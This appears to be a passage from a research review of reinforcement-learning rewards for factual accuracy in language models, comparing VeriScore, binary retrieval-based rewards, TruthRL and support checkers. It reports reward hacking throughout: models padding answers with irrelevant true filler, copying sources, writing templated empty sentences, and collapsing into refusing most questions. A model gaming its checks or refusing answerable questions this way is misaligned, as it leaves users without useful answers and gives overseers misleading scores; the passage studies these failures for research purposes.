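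| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training for precision alone produced answers with more supported claims than the untrained model's and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, by the scorer's count. Yet GPT-4o preferred these answers in only 43.5% of comparisons. The researchers infer that some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

The paper's introduction describes models that shorten their answers when rewarded only for factuality, but here the supported claims rose from 17.5 after the supervised stage to 30.0, well above the original 23.5. Possible reasons are the 1 added to the denominator and the supervised examples, which were generated with a prompt to include as many specific details as possible. The earlier runs that produced short answers may also have used a different reward or starting point.

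**Precision and detail.** This reward produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Adding claims usually forces a model into topics it knows less well, so precision should fall. Here the answers gained eight supported claims and precision rose by almost five points, which suggests that the extra claims were unusually easy. The researchers examined the answers and found more general statements that were true but less pertinent. Each such statement raises both precision and the count of supported facts, but it also reduces the relevant share of the answer that GPT-4o judges.

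The detail term was small, however. In an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim adds 0.0064 to the reward through the precision term and 0.0003 through the detail term. The detail term therefore strengthens the incentive to add a supported claim by about 5%, which seems a weak explanation for eight more claims per answer. The paper reports one result for each reward, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the gap.

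**Precision and relevance.** Replacing the detail term with the judge's verdict raised the win rate to 54.4%. Precision was 1.6 points lower than with the precision-only reward, but 23.1 points higher than in the untrained model. The trained model made 23% more supported claims than the untrained model and half as many unsupported ones. This reward lowered both the share and the number of unsupported claims, whereas LongReward lowered the share but not clearly the number.

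A favourable verdict adds 0.1 to the reward. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims to an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 raises its precision term by 0.05, so the padding lowers the total reward if it loses the verdict. For a shorter answer with 8 supported claims out of 10, the same padding adds 0.13, which would raise the total reward even if the verdict were lost.

When the reward combined precision, detail and relevance, with a small weight on detail, the model made 32.8 supported claims per answer and won 51.8% of comparisons, which is too close to 50% to show a real preference. With ten times that weight on detail, it made 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. The researchers used precision and relevance in the reward for their main model, without a separate term for detail.

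### What the model learned to write

The paper compares the two models' answers to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. In the untrained model's answer, a physician named John Watts founded the hospital in 1738, it had 170,000 emergency visits a year, and the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine was one of its psychiatrists. The trained model's answer gave 1736 as the founding year, named no founder and described the emergency department only as one of the city's busiest. It added the hospital's street address.

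The trained answer is clearly better, but it contains a lot of padding. The padding includes statements that the hospital, like many others, helped respond to COVID-19, that its location makes it accessible to many people, and that it remains an important institution. A claim extractor could count some of these statements as supported facts.

The results on the hardest questions suggest that easy claims contributed a lot to the gain. On Factory-Hard, a set of human-checked questions selected for difficulty, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2. DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 80 times as large, had a precision of 22.3%. The small model could not search the web, and it is unlikely to have learned so many obscure facts from 7,000 practice questions. It probably became better at choosing statements it could get right. With GPT-4o as the judge, its answers won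 only 47.1% of the time on this set, the lowest of the six win rates, even though precision rose the most.

### Preference pairs of equal length

The researchers also tried DPO on the same 4,000 questions. They collected ten answers to each question, using the same two worked examples as in the supervised stage, and measured each answer's precision with VeriScore. They kept a pair of answers only if the precisions differed by more than 10 percentage points and the lengths by no more than about 10%, a limit meant to stop DPO from simply favouring shorter answers. For each question, they used the qualifying pair with the largest difference in precision, which left 3,700 pairs.

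The DPO model's precision was 67.8%, almost equal to the main online model's 68.1%. It made 25.7 supported claims per answer, up from 17.5 before DPO, so matching the lengths of the paired answers apparently prevented shortening. But its win rate fell from 51.0% to 37.8%. Two answers of the same length can still differ in how specific they are. If one replaces a doubtful date with a safe general statement, it is preferred for its higher precision, and DPO trains the model to make such general statements.

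The paper presents this as a contrast between offline and online training, but the DPO pairs reflected precision alone, while the main online model's reward also included the judge's verdict on relevance. A fairer comparison is with the online model trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. On that basis, about two thirds of the 17-point gap between DPO and the main model came from the relevance term. The rest may come from online sampling or from the smoothed precision formula.

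### How independent the checks were

The researchers used different models for training and evaluation. Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked claims during training, while the smaller specialised models that come with VeriScore did so in the evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B judged the overall quality of answers during training, and GPT-4o judged it afterwards. Using separate models makes it less likely that the trained model just learned the quirks of one checker. But both versions of VeriScore count true statements even when they don't answer the question, so only GPT-4o's preferences could reveal that problem.

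The researchers did not have people check the answers, citing a cost of about $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers from each of two models would have cost only $1,600. They acknowledge that training against VeriScore may have biased the model toward the kinds of answers this scorer rates highly.

Amatya and colleagues had people check VeriScore, though on answers from their own models. Two annotators independently labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore tends to underestimate precision, and when used as a reward it penalizes many claims that people would have accepted, which further pushes a model toward widely documented generalities.

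Two other groups tried Meta's reward and found much smaller gains in precision. *Only Say What You Know* used it as a baseline for five models and measured the results with a version of VeriScore based on GPT-5.

| Model | Precision before | After | Recall before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 79.9% | 81.1% |
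| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Recall here is the number of supported claims relative to a target. The Llama models learned to state more supported facts at about the same precision, and the Qwen models changed little. On Factory-Hard, where Meta had reported the largest gain, Llama-3.1-8B's precision fell from 59% to 50%. The training questions differed from Meta's, and the weights in the reward may have too. The choice of checker also matters a great deal, because Meta's version of VeriScore gave the same model only 22% there before training, compared with 59% here.

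Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with Meta's reward for a tenth as many steps. Precision rose by one point on biographies and three points on other factual prompts, but the number of supported claims fell on both. Because the reward stayed flat, this run doesn't show what full training would have done.

They also counted claims that were supported but irrelevant, or "filler". Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies by the model trained on Meta's reward, and the reward was higher for biographies with more of it. They describe this as reward hacking. But this model was at the low end of the models that wrote long answers, which ranged from 36% to 46%. Their audit also found that only 55% of the claims the automatic filter removed as irrelevant were actually irrelevant. The study confirms that Meta's reward favors filler, but doesn't show that training made filler more common.

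As a side effect of training, the model declined to answer only 41% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, down from 81%, and its wrong answers rose from 15% of all questions to 53%. Almost all of this change came from the supervised stage rather than the reward, but a scorer that grades only long answers would not have detected it.

### Rewards based on a list of facts

Adding a term for detail to the reward lowered the win rate in Meta's experiment but raised it in one at Baidu. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. With FActScore as the factual reward, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers on LongFact in 29.6% of comparisons. When the reward also counted claims, the win rate was 70.3%.

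The judges' instructions probably explain part of this difference, and the win rates are hard to interpret without them. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so extra facts counted in an answer's favour. Meta's judge ranked answers by how well they followed the user's request. The extra claims in the Baidu experiment may also have been more useful, because its starting model may have given too few supported facts for the judge to rate its answers as comprehensive.

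Li and colleagues also tried to reward the right facts instead of a larger number of them. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept a list of about 11 important supported facts. Their reward combined three measures:

- the share of the listed facts that the answer states correctly
- the share it gets right among the listed facts it addresses
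- a small model's estimate of how likely each of the answer's claims is to be true, averaged over all its claims

General facts about immigration law would probably not appear on a list about Leon Wildes, so they would get no credit from it. They would still raise the average estimate of truth.

Results depended heavily on the balance between the truth estimate and the list. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, the 14-billion-parameter base model had a precision of 44% and a recall of 66% before this training. Training on the truth estimate alone raised precision to 72% but cut recall to 37%. Training on the list alone gave 42% and 68%. A mixture with half the weight on truth gave 55% and 68%, improving precision without lowering recall. The scorer takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 11 for a parallel version of VeriScore. But the list contains only facts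 that the base model mentioned in eight attempts, so an important fact missing from all eight would earn no credit for coverage.

### Shorter answers about supplied documents

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on faithfulness. In December 2025, this team from Peking University and Xiaomi trained two small reasoning models on a mixture of tasks, including answering questions about web documents of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. For long answers, the reward was 1 if a judge found every claim supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for giving little information. The training used no KL penalty.

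The table shows results before and after training for the version whose judge checked only the final answer. FACTS Grounding supplies a document with each question, while the biographies and LongFact test the model's own knowledge.

| Model and test | Answers with every claim supported | Share of claims supported | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 35% → 82% | 85% → 95% | 14.2 → 6.2 |
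| MiMo-7B, biographies | 1% → 21% | 19% → 33% | 19.7 → 9.6 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32% → 43% | 85% → 91% | 23.3 → 15.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 47% → 82% | 84% → 93% | 8.5 → 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5% → 44% | 29% → 52% | 16.6 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38% → 75% | 90% → 96% | 22.6 → 11.2 |

Both models became more accurate but made far fewer claims. On FACTS Grounding, MiMo's unsupported claims fell from about 2.1 to 0.3 per answer, but its supported claims also fell, from about 12 to 6. Giving the models the source document did not prevent the loss of detail that Meta's researchers had described when models answered without one.

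Refusals also improve these figures, because Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as fully supported. When they read the biographies, they found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the requests, so refusals may make up a large part of the 44%. The FACTS Grounding scores come from GPT-OSS-120B, which also supplied the training reward. On the other two tests, scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in training, also improved.

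The penalty for giving little information was too small to stop the shortening. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with 14 claims is free of errors 49% of the time, and one with 6 claims is free of errors 74% of the time. Even if the short answer receives the full penalty of 0.2 and the long one receives none, the short answer has the higher expected reward, 0.54 compared with 0.49.

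Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. In one, a judge compared each answer with the untrained model's and rewarded it for being more informative, with instructions to ignore accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. The team suspects that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate answers because the untrained model's long ones contained so many hallucinations. If so, the judge was in effect a second reward for accuracy, despite its instructions.

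The other approach gave an answer up to one extra point based on how many claims it made relative to the untrained model's answer. Answers grew longer late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of the three approaches on all three tests. The bonus counted unsupported claims too, so an invented claim raised it as much as a true one. The detail term in Meta's reward counted only supported claims, which removed the reward for inventing them, but the model could still add true statements that nobody had asked for.

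## A yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer instead of a graded score

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward instead of counting supported claims, to make the reward harder to exploit. The reward is 1 if a checker finds no conflict between the answer and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. It reduced hallucination more than a graded reward did, with little loss of general skill. But it also favored answers with less content, so training needed the KL penalty to limit this effect.

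### The checker and its rule

Chen and colleagues took requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4.1 select those whose answers contain checkable facts. They searched the web for each request before training, stored up to ten pages, and dropped requests with fewer than three. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a request.
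2. For each answer, a keyword search picks eight passages of 512 tokens from the stored pages.
3. Qwen3-32B reads the request, the whole answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer gets 1 or 0, and GRPO updates the policy.

The checker's instructions are to allow omissions and to pass information that the passages don't mention, so only a clear contradiction, such as a wrong date, earns a 0. This makes the reward a lenient test of factuality. Under the same rule, an invented recommendation to repaint the bridge would pass as long as the bridge report said nothing about painting.

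Checking the whole answer in one call made scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

### Why a binary reward might be harder to exploit

Chen and colleagues argue that a graded score gives partial credit for changes of style, so a model can raise its score without becoming more accurate. Their binary score gives no partial credit, and it doesn't depend on how a program splits the answer into claims. If the search returns irrelevant passages, every answer passes and the policy learns nothing from that request, whereas a scorer that requires support would penalize true claims.

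In theory, a binary reward also preserves the relative probabilities of answers without errors. As the first section explained, the exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), and a binary reward gives all error-free answers the same factor. If the original model wrote a detailed correct answer three times as often as a terse correct one, the trained model would too. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* states this preservation as a theoretical result. In practice, training only approximates the exact solution, and the checker makes mistakes.

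A yes-or-no verdict removes the incentive to pad answers with safe statements. If errors are independent, adding a statement that passes with probability p multiplies the answer's chance of a reward by p. Since p is never above 1, padding can't raise that chance.

By the same arithmetic, however, deleting a claim that has a 90% chance of passing raises the answer's chance of a reward by 11%. If the two errors in the ten-claim answer about the bridge contradict the report, that answer gets 0 and the one-claim answer gets 1. Precision gave them 0.8 and 1.0, so the binary rule penalizes the more useful answer much more heavily.

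### Results against graded rewards and DPO

Chen and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. They compared the binary reward with two alternatives, a graded reward from VeriScore and DPO on similar-length pairs ranked by VeriScore.

For long answers, the table shows the share of claims that evidence didn't support, averaged over biographies and questions about often obscure subjects. For short answers, it shows the share of questions that the model got wrong when it was free to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers on general requests, adjusted for length. The last column averages scores on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, including AlpacaEval.

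| Model and training | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| DPO | 58.7% | 68.5% | 39.6 | 58.1 |
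| Graded reward | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary reward | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

Hallucination fell by a large amount. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which were not used in the reward, measured it for long answers. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence didn't support it, even if the evidence didn't contradict it either. The policy therefore can't have reduced hallucination mainly by switching to claims that the training checker was unable to contradict.

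The binary reward's advantage over the graded reward is less clear. For the larger model's long answers it is only three points, almost all from the biographies. The difference on AlpacaEval is much bigger, and Chen and colleagues attribute the graded model's drop to reward hacking, since its answers became vaguer and more general. But they don't mention giving the graded reward a judge of relevance, which Meta's researchers had added to prevent this, so the binary reward may have beaten only the simplest kind of graded reward.

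Chen and colleagues also stopped a training run when the score on any skills test fell by more than 10%, and the graded runs ended after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000. When training ended therefore depended partly on the same tests used to show that the models kept their skills.

Three variants help show which parts of the rule matter. Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5, and general quality still suffered. A model can still gain from padding under such a threshold, since adding three safe statements to an answer with four supported claims out of ten raises its precision from 0.40 to 0.54, above the threshold. When they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the same checker gave a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned which styles the checker overrated. The benefit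 seems to require both a verdict on the whole answer and no partial credit.

### Shorter answers

On biographies, Qwen3-8B's claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. Dropping claims at random would have left only about four correct ones, so the model was clearly selective. These are net counts, though, and the model may have replaced some specific facts with easier ones. On AlpacaEval, answers also became shorter, but the win rate without the length adjustment stayed at 59%, which suggests that readers of ordinary answers lost little.

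This balance depended on the KL penalty. In a test of different penalty weights, a model trained with a weight of 0.001 earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Tripling the weight prevented this. The main 8-billion-parameter model was trained with the lower weight and did not collapse, so the safe value apparently has to be found for each model.

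*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward on tasks with supplied documents. It comes from the Peking University and Xiaomi team whose earlier reward had halved the number of claims per answer. The new reward was 1 only if no sentence was unsupported or contradicted, so an invented recommendation about painting the bridge would make the whole answer fail. In early runs with one model, answers shrank within a few steps, and the team added a penalty for very short ones.

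They also wrote a list of key points for each question and measured how much of the list each answer covered. The table shows results on FACTS Grounding, averaged over two judges. The combined reward weights the all-or-nothing verdict and coverage of the list equally.

| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
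| All-or-nothing | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Combined | 61% | 72% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 37% | 62% | 18.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 76% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Combined | 78% | 73% | 16.5 |

Unlike the biographies in Chen and colleagues' study, these answers lost content that readers needed. The stricter rule may explain this, as may the lack of a KL penalty among the published settings. The models here also had more correct content to lose, since about 70% of the claims in the biographies were wrong before training. Adding coverage to the reward reversed the loss, and for the second model it did so without reducing faithfulness. The coverage scores somewhat overstate the benefit of the combined reward, because the test lists came from the same procedure as the training lists.

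An all-or-nothing reward can also be too strict for the model to learn from. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, all their advantages are zero, so the group provides no signal. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers passed a pass-or-fail test based on a list of criteria. With six answers per group, at most 21 of the 1,000 groups provided any signal. Some of the failed answers had met about 90% of the criteria.

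### Declining to answer

For a short question, the binary reward is 1 for a correct answer or "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely declined to answer before training. After training, it declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people and things of varying fame, and 28% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
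|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20% → 18% | 71% → 27% | 22% → 40% |
| GPQA | 49% → 44% | 50% → 28% | 49% → 61% |

The model lost roughly one correct answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided on PopQA, and one for every five on GPQA. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess anyway, its accuracy was as high as before training, so training had not erased the facts.

The KL penalty explains this selectivity. The reward alone can't, because declining always earns the full reward and answering never earns more. With a small β, the exact solution removes wrong answers and keeps the original ratio of correct answers to refusals. Suppose the untrained model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 38% of the time and declines 2% of the time. The solution then answers correctly 97% of the time and declines 3% of the time. If the untrained model instead answers correctly only 1% of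 the time, answers wrongly 97% of the time and declines 2% of the time, the solution declines 67% of the time. On a new question, however, any answer could be wrong, so the reward alone would always favour declining.

### TruthRL's three values

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave refusals a value of their own: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Let q be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering has an expected reward of:

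q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1

This exceeds the 0 for declining when q is above 0.5. In general, if a correct answer earns c, a refusal u and a wrong answer w, answering pays when:

q > (u − w) / (c − w)

The table applies this to four rewards. KnowRL is one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced.

| Reward | Correct | Declines | Wrong | Answering pays when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
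| Accuracy only | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary retrieval-augmented | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents with the questions. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and the model declined to answer the remaining 24%. With the accuracy-only reward, 60.3% of answers were correct but 39.5% were wrong, because the model almost never declined. DPO left wrong answers at 43.7%.

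Changing the value of a refusal moved the model's behaviour in the direction the formula predicts.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays when q is above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the reward for declining to answer directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they measure performance as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the reward with 0 for declining. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the three versions score −23, −2 and +3, and the most cautious one scores highest.

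Scorer errors also move the threshold. Suppose a judge rejects 22% of correct answers and passes 42% of wrong ones, the average rates of the current FACTS judges on whole responses. An answer with probability q of being correct then passes with probability 0.42 + 0.36q, and TruthRL's reward favours answering whenever q is above 22%. If the judge passed no wrong answers but still rejected 22% of correct ones, the threshold would rise to 64%. In an extreme case, Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based check, and the model they were training declined 96% of questions and got essentially none right.

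### When training ends in refusal

Even with an accurate scorer, a model may not settle at the threshold. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used TruthRL's reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without giving it documents. After training, the model declined 83% of questions, and its correct answers fell from 23% to 12%. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contained only wrong answers and refusals. Declining always has a positive advantage in such a group, so the model learned to decline before it had learned to answer better.

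Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that, under certain conditions, a model can drift toward declining every question. One condition is that answering every question would lose points on average. As refusal becomes nearly certain, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty shrink together, so the penalty can't reverse the drift. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a dataset built to meet this condition. Within ten steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.0 to below 0.01 on questions it still got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

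Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty a developer chooses. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the model should need 80% confidence to answer. But when seven of eight sampled responses decline and one is wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65. A 1-point penalty would give the same advantage, and a correct answer in place of the wrong one would get +2.65. Once refusals dominate, the effective confidence threshold is therefore 50%, whatever the penalty.

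When Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL, the model collapsed into refusing to answer in every run that used the released learning rate or skipped the initial supervised stage.

Some newer rewards depend on what the model knows. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward for declining on the model's estimated ability to answer each question, and lowers it when refusals become too common. Gao and colleagues reward a refusal only if none of the sampled answers to the question is correct, and penalize it otherwise. Their training also begins with a stage that mostly rewards correct answers. On Natural Questions, their Llama-3.1-8B got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under TruthRL's reward. Because the model made more mistakes as it answered more questions, correct answers minus wrong ones rose by only 2.6 percentage points.

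## Training on a support checker: models that copy their sources

A model that answers from supplied passages can avoid errors by copying them, as well as by saying less or declining to answer. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues reported rewarding models for the share of their sentences that a checker found supported by the passages. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but one model copied so much that 81% of its answers contained no sentence of its own. Adding penalties for drift or copying led to emptier answers and more refusals. A reward that gives no credit for copied or empty sentences worked better, though it also has gaps.

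### Why copying raises the score

The checker was the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and a sentence counted as supported if it scored 0.5 or above. The reward, R, is the share of sentences in an answer that were supported.

Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. All other sentences count as written by the model. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of written sentences that it accepts. Then:

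R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the model writes itself (s_c > s_a), the model can raise its expected reward by copying more. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that take a few sentences to answer, the checker accepted 95.8% of the sentences an untrained Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. With 40% of sentences copied, the expected reward is 0.847 + 0.4 × 0.111 = 0.891. With 80% copied, it is 0.936, although the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

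The checker is mostly right to score copied sentences higher. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the errors, 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The human labels give a slope s_c − s_a of 0.103, close to the checker's 0.111 on ASQA, so a checker that never erred would reward copying almost as much. The flaw is in the training target, because a model can reach a high share of supported sentences by copying, without writing anything reliable itself.

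The checker also accepts sentences more often when they stay close to the source without copying it. Pham and colleagues sorted written sentences by their similarity to the nearest passage sentence. The checker accepted 75% of the least similar third and 91% of the most similar third. Some of that difference may reflect actual errors, which are easier to make in a loose paraphrase.

### Earlier evidence from summarisation

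Researchers noticed this link before anyone trained large models on faithfulness scores. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the recent progress in faithfulness was just copying. They found that three automatic faithfulness scores, one of them based on entailment, rose with the share of a summary's words that came from the source.

To find out, they sorted the training examples of a news headline dataset into four groups by how much the reference headlines copied from the source, and trained one model on each group. None of the models was trained specifically for faithfulness. The model trained on the group that copied least took 50% of the words in its headlines from the source, and human raters judged 72% of its headlines faithful. With the group that copied most, 87% of the words came from the source and raters judged 89% of the headlines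 faithful.

These four models provide a baseline for any level of copying. One published method, which drops training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2% and the share of words taken from the source from 76% to 80%. Interpolating between the two nearest baseline models gives about 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so the method did no better than training on more extractive examples. A second method, which trained only on words that a scorer labeled factual, also fell slightly below the baseline.

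Dreyer, Liu and colleagues found the same general pattern in human judgements of 10,200 summaries (*Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, 2021). Factuality usually fell as the wording moved away from the source, but how fast it fell depended partly on the model's training data.

Text can be faithful without being copied. Ladhak and colleagues used human ratings to pick the best of the four models' headlines for each article, favouring those that copied less. Among the chosen headlines, 98% were faithful and only 64% of the words came from the source. The models could often write a faithful headline in new words, but identifying it automatically was difficult.

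### What the trained models wrote

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with plain GRPO, with two kinds of penalty, and with DPO. They pooled 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, each with its retrieved passages. The table shows the results on separate ASQA questions.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
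| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

"Empty" sentences are those the checker accepts even when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The column gives their share of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself. Exact match is the percentage of reference short answers that appear in the model's text.

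Plain GRPO almost maximised the reward, while exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Copying can explain only part of the rise in reward. At the original acceptance rates, even an answer copied in full would have an expected reward of only 95.8, so the model must also have become better at picking sentences that the checker would accept. It had far fewer to pick, since its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. The drop in length directly explains some of the fall in exact match, because many ASQA questions have several correct short answers.

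Llama-3.1-8B exploited the same reward differently. Its reward reached 99.8, but its share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. It wrote templated sentences, most commonly "A film was made." and "A song was released." A developer who monitored only copying would have seen an improvement, even though exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

A different checker led to a similar problem in reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* used a checker called HHEM-2.1 to score each sentence of a model's reasoning. If the final answer was correct, a sentence earned 1 when the checker rated it faithful to the source and −1 when it did not. The models learned to add true sentences that contributed nothing new.

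That work tested two penalties. The first applied when a sentence closely resembled an earlier one, and grew if the model kept returning to the same point. The second applied to repeated strings of words. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the first penalty lowered the share of faithful answers only from 79.8% to 77.9%, while removing the second lowered it to 74.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing repeated wording. Neither penalty would apply to a model that made a different trivial statement each time.

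### How each defence moved the problem

The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled, from 6.1% to 14.7%, and answers became shorter and less informative. Pham and colleagues tested only one penalty strength, GRPO's default of β = 0.04, and argue that a stronger penalty would only reduce both the exploit and the gain in reward.

Some of the extra refusals were justified. Across all the models and question sets, 79% of the KL-trained models' refusals were to questions that the passages didn't answer, according to a judge model. Pham and colleagues count every rise in refusals as an exploit, which makes this defence look somewhat worse than it was.

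The copy penalty subtracted λ times the share of copied words from the reward. To stop copying from raising the reward, λ was set to the gap between the two acceptance rates on the training questions, which was 0.071 for this model. This worked, and copying fell to 11.8%. But the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and exact match fell further than under plain GRPO.

Refusals contain few copied words, and the checker seems to accept them. The share of empty sentences, 67.4%, is close to the refusal rate, which suggests that the checker usually accepted a statement that the passages lack the answer even when given no passages. On ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations, the same model refused 95% of the time. Nearly half of the refusals under the copy penalty, unlike those of the KL-trained models, were to questions that the passages answered at least in part.

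DPO increased copying to 53.4%. This is unsurprising because the pairs were ranked by R, and even before training, picking the highest-scoring of eight sampled answers favoured answers with more copying on every model and question set. Pham and colleagues then restricted training to pairs whose answers had nearly equal shares of copied words and differed by at most one sentence in length. Copying still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%. Perhaps the preferred answers stayed closer to the passages in ways that the five-word rule doesn't count, and the model generalised from that.

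This result matters for other methods that use closely matched pairs. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) pairs two similarly worded summaries of the same document, such as a model's two most likely outputs. It applies DPO only to pairs where two scorers agree on which summary is better. Similar wording should focus the training on facts instead of style, and requiring agreement removes many labels that a single scorer got wrong. The paper reports more factual summaries from models of 406 million to 7 billion parameters.

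But agreement between the two scorers doesn't remove a bias they share. One measures similarity to the source and the other measures entailment, so both could prefer the summary that copies more, even when the two summaries differ by only a few words. Gains from training on such pairs need to be compared at equal levels of copying, as Ladhak and colleagues did.

### Giving credit to sentences instead of answers

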